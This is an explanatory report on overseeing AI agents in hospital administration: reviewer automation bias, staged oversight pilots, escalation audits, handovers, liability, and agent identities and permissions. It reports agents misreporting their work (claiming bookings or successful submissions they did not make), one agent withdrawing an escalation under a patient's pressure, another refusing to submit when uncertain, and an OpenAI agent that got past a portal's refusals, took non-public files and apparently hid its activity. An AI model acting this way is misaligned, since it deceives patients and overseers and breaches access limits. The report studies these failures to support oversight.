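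Asking reviewers for their own judgment first is a more direct way to counter automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice about the nutritional content of meals. In one, people had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice. Overall, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation of the advice did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

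Judging every case independently would take reviewers about as much work as doing the task by hand. A hospital could instead ask for an independent judgment only on the question most likely to decide the case. In the MRI example, the reviewer could enter the procedure code from the doctor's order before seeing the agent's choice. The hospital could also have reviewers judge a small random sample of cases entirely on their own. Comparing those judgments with the other reviews would show how much the agent's answer was influencing reviewers who saw it.

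A third method is to plant errors. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they find. A hospital could put a few faulty requests in the approval queue each week, provided that the software stops any the reviewer approves from reaching a payer.

Planted errors also let a hospital estimate how many real ones it is missing. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If they also find 30 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 50 real errors, and reviewers missed about 20 of them. The estimate is sound only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, so some of the planted errors should be omissions.

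The nutrition experiment used people recruited online, and airport screeners look for a few kinds of object in pictures. Improvements in those settings may not carry over to staff who check an agent's forms, so a hospital that borrows these methods should measure how often its staff catch errors before and after the change.

### Human checkpoints in published agents

Researchers who build health care agents often leave out the human reviewer. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) examined 49 studies of language model agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. Six studies (about 12%) fully implemented human involvement during the agent's work, one (2%) did so partially, and 42 (86%) did not implement it.

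Vatsal and colleagues counted a feature as absent if a paper claimed it without giving a concrete procedure or an evaluation, so some of the 42 may have mentioned human oversight without showing how it would work. The survey also covered research systems rather than live deployments, and many of those systems answered medical questions or simulated a diagnosis, so they took no action that a person would need to approve. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of the share of hospital agents that run without review.

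Most of these studies therefore give a hospital little evidence about how an agent and a reviewer perform together. Vatsal and colleagues recommend building checkpoints as explicit gates, with an approval queue and an uncertainty threshold above which a person must check the agent's work. They found even less on error recovery, which only about 4% of the studies fully implemented.

### Utah's staged oversight

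A pilot in Utah shows how a reviewer's role can shrink in steps as evidence accumulates. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments. Prescribing carries different risks from office work, so the pilot is useful here for its design. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts the company from certain state rules for 12 months, provided it follows its safety protocol. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement.

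ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
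3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It also sends the state monthly reports with patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

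By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 cases would rule out an error rate above about 3%, and finding none in 500 would rule out a rate above about 0.6%. An office with 1,000 cases a day could still have up to 30 errors a day at the first limit and six at the second. These limits hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch a share d of errors, the limit after n cases with no detected errors becomes 3 / (n × d). If they catch 60%, the limit rises to 5% after 100 cases and 1% after 500.

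The pilot's target of 95% agreement allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%. A sample of 500 patients is also too small to reveal much about rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such reactions among 500 patients (0.999^500).

Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is counted, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors agreed with the AI 97% of the time. Doctronic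 would miss a 95% target like Nolla's by the first count but meet it by the second.

The second doctor looked only at the disagreements, so any recommendation that the first doctor wrongly approved stayed in the 91%. Automation bias would produce errors of this kind. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the sample was small, but the state has begun an independent review. In an earlier update, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and said none of the disagreements the office had received carried more than minor-to-moderate risk. At that point a clinician still had to authorize every request, so the lack of incidents reflects the work of both the AI and the clinicians.

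The two doctors in Nolla's first stage should catch more errors than one would. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. They will catch fewer if the same plausible but wrong prescriptions mislead both.

The final stage is much weaker at finding individual mistakes. If the AI makes 20 errors in a month, each has a 10% chance of being in the sample. Assuming doctors detect 60% of the errors they review, each error has a 6% chance of being found this way, and the chance that they find none of the 20 is about 29%. Reviewing every escalation and side effect helps catch errors that cause noticeable problems, but a patient who receives an ineffective cream may not report anything.

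A hospital could apply the same stages to authorization requests, starting with a reviewer approving every submission. It would need to define the stages by time as well as by number of cases, as Nolla does. An office with 1,000 cases a day would finish the first 100 before lunch, long before any payer had replied, and all 100 might have gone to the same portal. The hospital should also return to the first stage when the vendor changes the model or a payer redesigns its form, because the earlier clean cases are weak evidence of how the agent will handle the new conditions.

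## When should an agent hand a case to a person, and does it?

If staff review every case, they lose much of the time an agent saves, so a hospital would prefer the agent to pick out the cases that need a person. An agent escalates a case when it hands it to a person instead of acting on it. An escalation is missed if the agent acts on a case it should have handed over, and unnecessary if the agent hands over a case it would have completed correctly.

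When an agent fails to escalate a case that needs a person, the resulting error can lead an insurer to refuse a scan or force a hospital to postpone an operation. An unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of staff time and makes the patient wait until someone reviews the case. If there are many unnecessary escalations, staff may also start to approve cases without reading them closely.

A hospital has to measure both missed and unnecessary escalations, because an agent could avoid either error entirely by handing over all its cases or none of them. An overall escalation rate, such as the 0.77% of calls for Polaris 4, does not show how many escalations were missed or unnecessary.

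### When a handover is worth its cost

Suppose the agent's proposed action has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action costs C. A review costs R, and the reviewer catches a share d of errors. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is p × C. If it escalates, the hospital pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, for a total of R + p × (1 − d) × C. Escalating is cheaper when:

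p × d × C > R

If an error costs $500, a review costs $6 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, a 2% risk of error justifies escalation because the review prevents $8 of expected harm (0.02 × 0.8 × $500). At a 1% risk, the review prevents only $4, so escalation is not justified. The break-even risk is R / (d × C), where R is the cost of a review, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches and C is the cost of an error. In this example, it is 1.5%.

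The break-even point depends heavily on how much an error costs and how many errors reviewers catch. For an error that costs $5,000, it falls to 0.15%, so a person should probably approve nearly every such case. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, as in the experiment with AI-drafted messages, it rises to 3.6% for the $500 error, and fewer escalations are worth paying for even though the agent is no safer.

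DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule but assume that a person resolves every escalated case correctly. Under that assumption, the agent should escalate whenever its confidence is below 1 − R/C, which is 98.8% in the $500 example. They also prove that a consistent bias in the agent's confidence, in either direction, raises the expected cost. For example, if the agent estimates a 3% risk as 1%, it will act alone, even though a $6 review would prevent $12 of expected harm.

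The rule also assumes that someone is free to take the case. If an agent escalates 150 cases a day and staff can clear 120, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 300 after two working weeks. Each review then costs more than $6, because it delays another case. Staff should start with the cases where p × d × C is largest, and the hospital has to add reviewers or let the agent keep more of the low-risk cases. An urgent case at night needs a call to whoever is on duty, because waiting for the morning queue may take too long.

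### Models have very different thresholds

Models do not follow a cost rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a hotel guest would cancel. Each decision came with a simple prediction and its accuracy. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which belong to the same family. An office that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could see its escalations jump even if its cases stayed the same.

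Telling a model how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation helped in some cases. When the instructions said it was four times as bad, GPT-5-mini made the better choice under that weighting 75.8% of the time, up from 64.7%, and 87.1% of the time when it also used more reasoning. Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision it was not trained on.

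However, the researchers had given the trained model the accuracy figure that the calculation needs. Without it, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The model had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate its own chance of error, which is the harder of the two tasks in a real office.

### Carrying on when the agent should stop

The tube-feeding order in HealthAdminBench is a good test of escalation because the agent should stop. The required evaluation is from April 2025, which is too old, so the agent should put the order on hold and leave a note saying why.

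*The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) reports that many agents fail this task even though they can read the date. They don't recognize that they should stop, so they continue, and some try to submit or fax the papers. Handler gives no count, so it is unclear how common this is.

An agent can be sure of the facts and still be about to take the wrong action. In the example, an agent may be 99% sure, correctly, that the evaluation dates from April 2025. But p in the cost rule is the probability that the next action is wrong. Here that action is faxing an invalid order, so p is close to 100%. An agent that escalates only when it is unsure of the facts would never escalate this case.

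### Checking endlessly when the agent should act

CHI-Bench gives an example of the opposite problem. Its handbook includes procedures for each role and a library of medical policies. Chen and colleagues removed the procedures, the library or both, and ran GPT-5.5 on all 75 tasks each time.

In utilization management, removing the procedures cut the agent's success rate from 32.0% to 17.3%, while removing the medical library made little difference. In prior authorization, the agent did slightly better with neither the procedures nor the library than with only one of them. With only one, it kept verifying the request and refused to submit it when uncertain, whereas with neither it submitted the request, which passed the grading.

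This comparison suggests that adding policy documents can make an agent more hesitant without making it better at judging which cases to hold. It compares cut-down versions of the handbook, so it does not show that the full handbook made the agent worse. It is also not a good reason to remove the rules, because an agent that submits without reading them will also submit requests that it should hold.

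Refusing to submit is also not the same as escalating, because nobody else takes over the case.

### An audit of 400 simulated cases

The most detailed test of escalation in health care work appeared in October 2026. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, wrote 40 short scenarios. There were ten each on updating notes, answering questions from supplied evidence, replying to patients' messages and routing calls to a nurse line. They filled in each scenario in two ways and made five versions of it, for a total of 400 episodes:

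- Clean: the information is complete and clear.
- Missing: a fact that the decision depends on is absent.
- Stale: an outdated automatic summary appears after the newer information.
- Conflicting: two sources disagree, or the patient plays down worrying findings.
- Late risk: a danger sign arrives only after the request.

The model had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. For instance, it should answer a routine request for more thyroid medication when the information is complete, and ask for the dose if it is missing. If the patient then reports palpitations, tremor and weight loss, it should escalate.

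Zheng and colleagues tested five small open-weight models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters. They set aside 80 episodes for tuning and reported results on the other 320, of which 100 required escalation. For the results below, they told each model to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information, and warned it that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The last two columns show the results with a rule-based controller added.

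| Model | Right action, clean episodes | Right action, conflicting episodes | Missed escalations | Missed, with controller | Unnecessary, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46% | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32% | 24% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48% | 12% | 17% |

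Accuracy on clean episodes was a poor guide to whether a model would escalate when it should. Qwen3-1.7B got 91% of clean episodes right, but it also answered in 91% of the episodes that required escalation, so it seems to have answered almost everything. Without the controller, the models' escalation errors were almost entirely missed escalations, and none of the models escalated in more than 2% of the episodes that did not require it.

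Some models recognized the danger but responded too mildly. In the thyroid case, Gemma named the symptoms of an overactive thyroid but asked a clarifying question instead of escalating. Llama asked for clarification in 70% of the episodes that required escalation. The detailed instructions raised Gemma's missed escalations from 36% to 48%, because it asked questions in cases that it had escalated with a plain prompt. The same instructions reduced Qwen3.5-9B's missed escalations from 48% to 32%.

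### Why the controller failed on new wording

The controller was ordinary software that searched each episode for set phrases. It looked for signs of conflict (C), missing information (M) and high-risk symptoms (H), scored each as 1 or 0, and combined them with the model's stated confidence:

risk = w_u × (1 − confidence) + w_c × C + w_m × M + w_h × H

The researchers chose the weights, w, using the 80 tuning episodes. If the risk passed the upper of two thresholds, the controller escalated the case. If it passed only the lower threshold and the model had chosen to answer, the controller asked for clarification instead.

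For Qwen3.5-9B, the controller caught eight more of the 100 cases that required escalation and added 12 unnecessary escalations among the other 220. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed escalation is than an unnecessary one. Zheng and colleagues gave one point for each correct decision and subtracted one for an unnecessary escalation and five for a missed one. The controller improved all five models' scores on that scale. If the penalty for a missed escalation had been only twice that for an unnecessary one, Qwen3.5-9B would have gained nothing. If it had been 20 times as large, escalating every episode would have scored better than using this controller. The gain for Qwen3.5-9B also disappeared when the researchers excluded episodes with more than one acceptable action.

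The controller's larger weakness was its dependence on exact phrases. In a test of 30 trigger phrases and one paraphrase of each, it recognized all the originals but none of the paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath" and "unspecified" for "not stated". It also raised false alarms because some search patterns matched parts of unrelated words. For example, a pattern for a numb arm matched the letters inside "pharmacy, lot number".

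Zheng and colleagues wrote the paraphrases to avoid the controller's phrases, so the controller would probably recognize some of the wording in real notes. But they also knew the scenarios when they wrote the controller's phrases, so it did better in the main test than it would elsewhere. A model that compares meanings instead of exact words recognized nine of the ten paraphrased danger signs, but only three of the ten paraphrases for missing information.

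The audit has other limits. One author decided the right action for every episode, and no clinician checked these decisions. The 400 episodes come from only 40 scenarios, so they are not independent. The audit did not include frontier models, so its results cannot be applied to them.

### Routine requests that hide a risk

Stronger models are better at handing cases to a person, but mainly when the danger is obvious. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in conversations with simulated patients. Each model was given the same 1,200 scenarios and had tools to book appointments, request refills, message the patient's doctor and join a queue for a video visit. Two language models graded the conversations.

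One grade, for triage, measured whether the agent asked enough questions before acting and recommended the right level of care. Pass rates ranged from 32% for the two weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates don't measure how often agents handed cases to a person, because the right level of care is sometimes self-care at home.

Agents at every level reliably escalated clear emergencies, but they often processed ordinary requests from at-risk patients without asking any clinical questions. For example, a patient might ask to change pharmacies when their record mentions suicidal thoughts and their symptoms are getting worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 95% of conversations on task accuracy but only 36% on triage, so an agent can do the clerical work well and still miss the reason to involve a nurse. The weakest agents sometimes escalated correctly, then withdrew the escalation when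 the patient objected.

Vatanparvar and colleagues also redesigned the agent so that its questions depended on how complicated the patient's health was, instead of on what the patient had asked for. The average triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36 out of 5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 3.77 to 4.30 for Claude Sonnet 5. The choice between those two models made much less difference. The researchers tested the new agent on the same benchmark whose results they had used to design it, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. The graders also scored triage about half a point lower than clinicians did, so the pass rates may be too low.

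On a hospital's booking line, the agent, or the software around it, has to check the record as well as the patient's request to decide whether a person should take the call.

### Fixed triggers, confidence thresholds and checking agents

A hospital can decide which cases to escalate in several ways:

| Method | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, such as "escalate if the evaluation is over six months old" | Dates, codes, record numbers and steps that nobody can undo | Misses anything that nobody wrote a rule for |
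| Confidence threshold | Tasks on which the agent's confidence has matched its results | Agents are often just as confident when they are wrong |
| Separate checking agent | Free text and judgments that a simple rule cannot cover | Can make the same mistakes as the first agent, and costs more |

Fixed triggers are the most dependable method for facts that the software stores in a separate field. A rule that subtracts one date from another does not depend on wording, so it avoids the weakness of the controller in the audit. It would stop the tube-feeding order every time if the evaluation's date is in a field and not only in a scanned letter.

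Confidence thresholds have much weaker support. In the audit, the models' average stated confidence was between 83% and 95%, and it hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule that used confidence alone, and it changed none of the models' decisions.

Larger models have the same problem on programming tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would complete each of 100 tasks. After seeing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, and the true rate was 22%. Before any work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. In the $500 example, an agent that is 99% confident should act alone, so under the cost rule most of these failures would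 not have been handed to a person.

Overconfidence would be easy to correct if confidence were still lower on average for failures than for successes. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 after seeing the finished work, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their confidence often fell during a task, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so a drop in confidence would be a poor reason to hand the case to a person.

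The reviewers in that study were effectively checking agents, and telling them to look for faults helped. With ordinary instructions, they gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the failed tasks. When told to find bugs first, they did so for only 45%, though the cost of each review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally for successes and failures, so raising the threshold would have worked just as well. These models are several generations old, and the tasks were not administrative, so a hospital should test a checking agent on its own cases. The checking agent may do better if it is built on a different model from the agent it checks.

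Agents' tools may add to the problem. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for finding evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. Searching a long chart is similar, but it is unclear whether it has the same effect.

Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the outcome of its task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such training would therefore be more useful for an agent that always fails the same requests than for one that fails at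 random.

A 12-point gap is still far too wide for the $500 example, where the decision depends on whether the risk is 1% or 2%. For now, confidence is more useful for deciding which cases staff should look at first than for deciding which cases nobody needs to see. Whichever method a hospital uses, staff still have to check a random sample of the cases the agent kept.

### What a handover must contain

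An escalation saves little if the person who receives it has to start the case again. Bedi and colleagues' step-by-step instructions for the tube-feeding order specify what the agent's note should contain. The table compares that note with what a colleague would need to know.

| What the colleague needs to know | In the tube-feeding note |
|---|---|
| Which case it is | Sofia Garcia, order for a feeding pump |
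| Why the agent stopped | The evaluation is from April 2025, and Medi-Cal requires one from the last six months |
| What has to happen, and who can do it | Dr. Emily Foster must provide a new evaluation |
| What the agent has done so far | Put the order on hold and sent no fax to the supplier |
| How soon someone must act | Not included |
| What the patient should do in the meantime | Not included |

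The missing items matter for a patient who depends on tube feeding. PatientAgentBench's tool for messaging a doctor has fields for urgency, when the symptoms began, how severe they are and which medications are relevant. Urgent messages are due a reply in four hours, and routine ones in 24 to 48 hours. An administrative handover needs an equivalent field for the payer's deadline.

The note should also state exactly what the agent has already done. If a submission timed out, the agent should write that the outcome is unknown and include the time of the attempt and any confirmation number.

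Yao and colleagues propose scoring a handover by the share of required fields that are present and correct. This score is easy to automate, but it treats all fields as equally important. A note with seven of eight fields correct would score 88% even if the missing one was the name of the doctor who has to act. A hospital should decide which fields are essential and have the software reject any handover that lacks one of them.

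The software should also confirm that the handover arrived. In PatientAgentBench, the weakest agent often told patients that it had booked an appointment or requested a refill when it had not used the tool to do so. It could also tell a patient that a nurse will call when it has not handed over the case. The worklist should name an owner for each case, and the software should alert someone else if nobody opens the case in time.

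## Who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake?

A patient cannot sue an agent and a licensing board cannot discipline one, so responsibility for its mistakes falls on the people and organizations around it: the clinician, the hospital, the vendor that sells the agent, the developer of the underlying model and the payer. Which of them is accountable for a particular mistake depends on what each one controlled and what anyone can prove afterwards.

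### One wrong code and five parties

In the earlier MRI example, the doctor orders a scan without dye (code 72148), but the agent requests one without and then with dye (72158). Suppose the payer refuses the request. The agent has already cleared the case from the worklist, so nobody sees the refusal for three weeks, and the patient's back surgery has to wait for the scan.

| Party | What it controls | Records that could show its part |
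|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The order, the notes and sometimes the final approval | The signed order and any approval, with times |
| Hospital | The choice of agent, its permissions, staff review and the worklist | Access logs, review records and the worklist's history |
| Agent vendor | The harness, instructions, tools and built-in checks | Each tool call, the page the agent saw and the software version |
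| Model developer | The model's training and updates | Model versions, release dates and known faults |
| Payer | The form, the coverage rules and the decision | The request as it arrived, the decision and the reason for it |

One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops the models behind its computer-use agents and sells the agents too.

The wrong code could have got onto the payer's form in several ways. The doctor may have picked it by mistake and the agent copied it. The agent may have misread a correct order, perhaps after a model update. The payer's portal may have filled in the field itself. A clerk may also have approved the form without noticing the error.

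Investigators can separate some of these causes by comparing the order, the agent's tool call and what the payer received. If the order contains 72148 and the tool call contains 72158, the agent introduced the error. If the tool call contains 72148 but the payer received 72158, the portal or the connection changed it. The agent's own report is weaker evidence, since the agents in Li's experiment usually reported success after creating a duplicate.

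It is harder to tell whether the model or the harness was at fault. The vendor can rerun the case with the recorded inputs, but a few correct reruns don't show that the vendor wasn't at fault, because an agent may not repeat its mistake. If the agent makes this error in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance that 20 reruns will all come out right (0.98^20).

The wrong code also explains only part of the delay. Since January 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover many Medicare patients, to answer a standard request for a service within seven days. If the follow-up worklist had not been cleared, the hospital could have corrected the code within days. The cleared worklist caused most of the three-week delay, and the hospital is partly responsible for that. A patient who sues for negligence would generally have to prove that somebody failed to take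 reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. If the surgeon had no opening for a month, the delay may not have harmed the patient.

### How contracts move the cost

A contract between a hospital and a vendor can determine who pays for a mistake, regardless of who made it. The vendor may promise to cover the hospital's losses (an indemnity) but cap the amount. If the patient settles for $300,000 and the cap is one year's fees of $100,000, the hospital pays the remaining $200,000. The vendor's contract with the model developer may contain a similar cap or exclude such losses.

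The conditions on a vendor's liability matter as much as the cap. A vendor might agree to pay only if hospital staff checked every submission. It could then refuse if the hospital had turned off that step to save time, or if the clerk had approved the form at a glance. Under such a clause, the hospital pays for the errors its reviewers miss, and experiments suggest that reviewers miss many.

Contracts between companies do not bind the patient, who can still sue any party that owed a duty of care. According to a summary by the Kansas Hospital Association, federal rules also prohibit a Medicare Advantage plan from requiring a hospital to cover the plan's liability for harm caused by denying medically necessary care. That protection might not help in the MRI example, because the plan refused a scan that the doctor never ordered.

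A hospital can also use the contract to secure evidence. It needs the right to obtain the agent's full logs, a retention period long enough for a patient to bring a claim, and notice before the vendor changes the model. Without these terms, the vendor may hold the only records that could show it was at fault.

### Who should bear the liability?

The case for holding the clinician responsible is that clinicians are licensed, know the patient, have professional duties and can stop a bad request. Dinc and Ardic want agents to do the preparatory work while clinicians keep responsibility for final decisions, so that someone answers to the patient for them. However, a doctor who signs a correct order but never sees the agent's form cannot prevent a wrong code. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

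Hospitals have more control because they choose the agent, decide which cases it receives and can take away its access. They can also insure against losses, and patients already know to approach them. A Canadian tribunal used similar reasoning in 2024 when it held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That was a small consumer claim, so it does not settle how a court would treat a medical one. However, Bettelheim (2026) notes in *Health care's emerging risk* that providers could face major lawsuits if an agent contributes to a bad outcome.

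The argument for vendor liability is strongest when the same fault affects many customers. Suppose a fault causes 400 errors a year across 20 hospitals, each error costs $500, and fixing the fault would cost $60,000. The total loss is $200,000 a year, so the fix is worth making. But each hospital loses only $10,000, so none would pay for the fix alone. A vendor liable for all 400 errors would have a clear reason to fix the fault.

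Vendors can argue that they don't control a hospital's outdated records or how many reviewers it employs. Model developers are even less involved in the hospital's work, and may know nothing about the payer or its rules. Developers have a weaker case when an update to the model introduced the error, because nobody else could have prevented the change.

Payers control the last step and design the portals that receive requests. A portal that accepts a duplicate, or loses an attachment without showing an error message, can turn a small mistake into a long delay. The payer is the obvious party to hold accountable for a wrongful denial or a missed deadline, though it would be unfair to make it liable for every incorrect request it refuses.

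People also disagree about whether patients should have to prove fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. This helps patients who cannot inspect a model or its logs. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes this approach and expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers injury but not purely financial loss. The main argument against strict liability is that it may discourage vendors from selling agents that make fewer mistakes than the staff they replace, because vendors would have to pay for errors whose cost now falls on patients or hospitals.

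For administrative errors, the most practical arrangement is probably for the patient to claim compensation from the hospital, which then recovers its costs from whichever other party caused the error. This spares the patient from investigating several organizations. It also gives hospitals a reason to keep good records of what the agent did, since they will have trouble recovering anything without them.

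### Whose login did the agent use?

An agent needs an account to open a chart or a portal. The quickest solution is to let it use a staff member's login, but the hospital's system may then record the agent's actions as that person's.

| | The agent uses the doctor's login | The agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who entered the code? | The log names the doctor | The log names the agent and the doctor it acted for |
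| Who approved it? | The log cannot separate approval from entry | The log names the approver, or shows that there was none |
| Which software acted? | Unknown | The log gives the agent's version and model |
| How can staff stop it? | Lock the doctor out as well | Suspend the agent's account |

The best available figures on the identities agents work under come from *The Agentic AI Trust Gap*, a survey published in September 2026 by Imprivata, which sells access management software. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 American health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 35% of the organizations ran agents in clinical workflows under a clinician's delegated identity, 16% used only service accounts, which belong to software, and 46% used a mix of the two.

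These shares add up to 97%, although only 28% of the organizations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them. Either some leaders were describing their plans, or the question went only to those with agents. A well-designed system can record both the agent and the person it acts for, so a delegated identity need not be like a shared password. The survey therefore shows that agents often act with clinicians' authority, but it doesn't measure how often logs fail to distinguish an agent's actions from a clinician's.

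*Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that staff at 72% of surveyed organizations deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". The figure is a share of organizations, not of tools, and it includes the use of tools that are not agents. In the same survey, 86% of leaders felt confident that they could fully control and govern what agents do, but only 17% thought their existing identity systems were adequate without changes.

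Appointing a head of AI does not seem to prevent unapproved deployment. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 73% of leaders at organizations with a chief AI officer reported unapproved deployment, compared with 54% at those with a chief information officer. Brinsa reports Imprivata's suggestion that dedicated AI leaders may simply find more of it.

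Imprivata has a commercial interest in these results because in March it launched a product for managing agents' identities (Imprivata, 2026). Brinsa also notes that the report omits the response rate, the recruitment method and the wording of the questions. But a second survey supports the same conclusion. Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, reports that 70% of 151 health care leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. A tool built with AI need not be an agent, so the two percentages measure different things.

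### Limits on each action

An agent's permission to open a chart doesn't determine what it may do there. Brinsa argues that permission to prepare an authorization request should not include permission to submit it, and that access granted for one patient's case should end when the case does. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider credentials that limit an agent to a particular task for a set time.

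Tsipursky (2026), in *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, proposes that hospitals write down, for each agent, a responsible person, the systems and data it may use, the actions it may take alone and those that need approval. For the MRI request, the map might look like this:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read this patient's referral, coverage and relevant notes | Allowed until the case closes |
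| Fill in a draft on the payer's portal | Allowed |
| Submit the request | Only after a named person approves this exact draft |
| Change the doctor's order | Never |
| Clear the case from the worklist | Only with a confirmation number and a follow-up date |

The clerk's approval should apply only to the exact draft they reviewed, because an agent could otherwise change a code afterward. The software can store a digital fingerprint of the approved form and block any form that doesn't match.

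A map has no effect unless software enforces it. A FHIR server can let a program read some kinds of record and refuse everything else. A computer-use agent is harder to restrict, because an ordinary staff login lets it click every button the staff member can. The hospital can create an account with fewer permissions for the agent, although a payer's portal may offer only one kind of account. It can also have the harness block the submit button until someone approves.

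Telling an agent to respect a limit is a weaker safeguard. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia when a government statistics portal repeatedly refused its requests. Brinsa reports that the agent found another way in, retrieved non-public files and, according to the agency that runs the portal, wrote records to an internal server. Officials said it did not appear to have taken personal data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group cited by Bettelheim, reported that the agent also seemed to try to conceal its activity. A hospital should therefore store an agent's logs where the agent cannot change them.

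Limits on individual agents may also fail when agents can share credentials or pass tasks to one another. For example, an agent allowed to read charts but not send messages could pass a patient's notes to one allowed to send messages but not read charts. Tsipursky warns that restricting each agent separately will not always limit what they can do together, so the permission map has to cover handovers too.

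### The uninvited note-taker in Ontario

An incident at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, shows how a forgotten permission can cause harm without a break-in. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario described it in *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the unnamed hospital.

On September 23, 2024, doctors held an online meeting to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting and recorded it. The account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting invitation, against hospital policy, and the organizer had never removed him from the invite list. When he installed Otter on his own device that month, the tool found the meeting in his personal calendar.

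After the meeting, the tool automatically emailed 65 people a summary and a link to the transcript. The recording included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. Fifty-three people confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

Scassa calls the tool agentic in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. It joined the meeting and shared the results without anyone telling it to that day, but it was a transcription tool following its settings. Nothing in the commissioner's letter suggests that a language model chose those actions, and the tool could not submit a request or change a chart. The case is evidence about access and responsibility, not about the reliability of agents.

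Several people could have prevented the breach. The doctor could have used his work address, the organizer could have removed him from the invitation, and someone in the meeting could have noticed the extra participant. The commissioner's office nevertheless addressed its recommendations to the hospital, as the custodian of the patients' information. The hospital had told the former doctor to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he never replied. The office recommended that the hospital contact Otter itself, audit how it removes departing staff from its systems, and require hosts to approve each participant who joins a meeting about patients.

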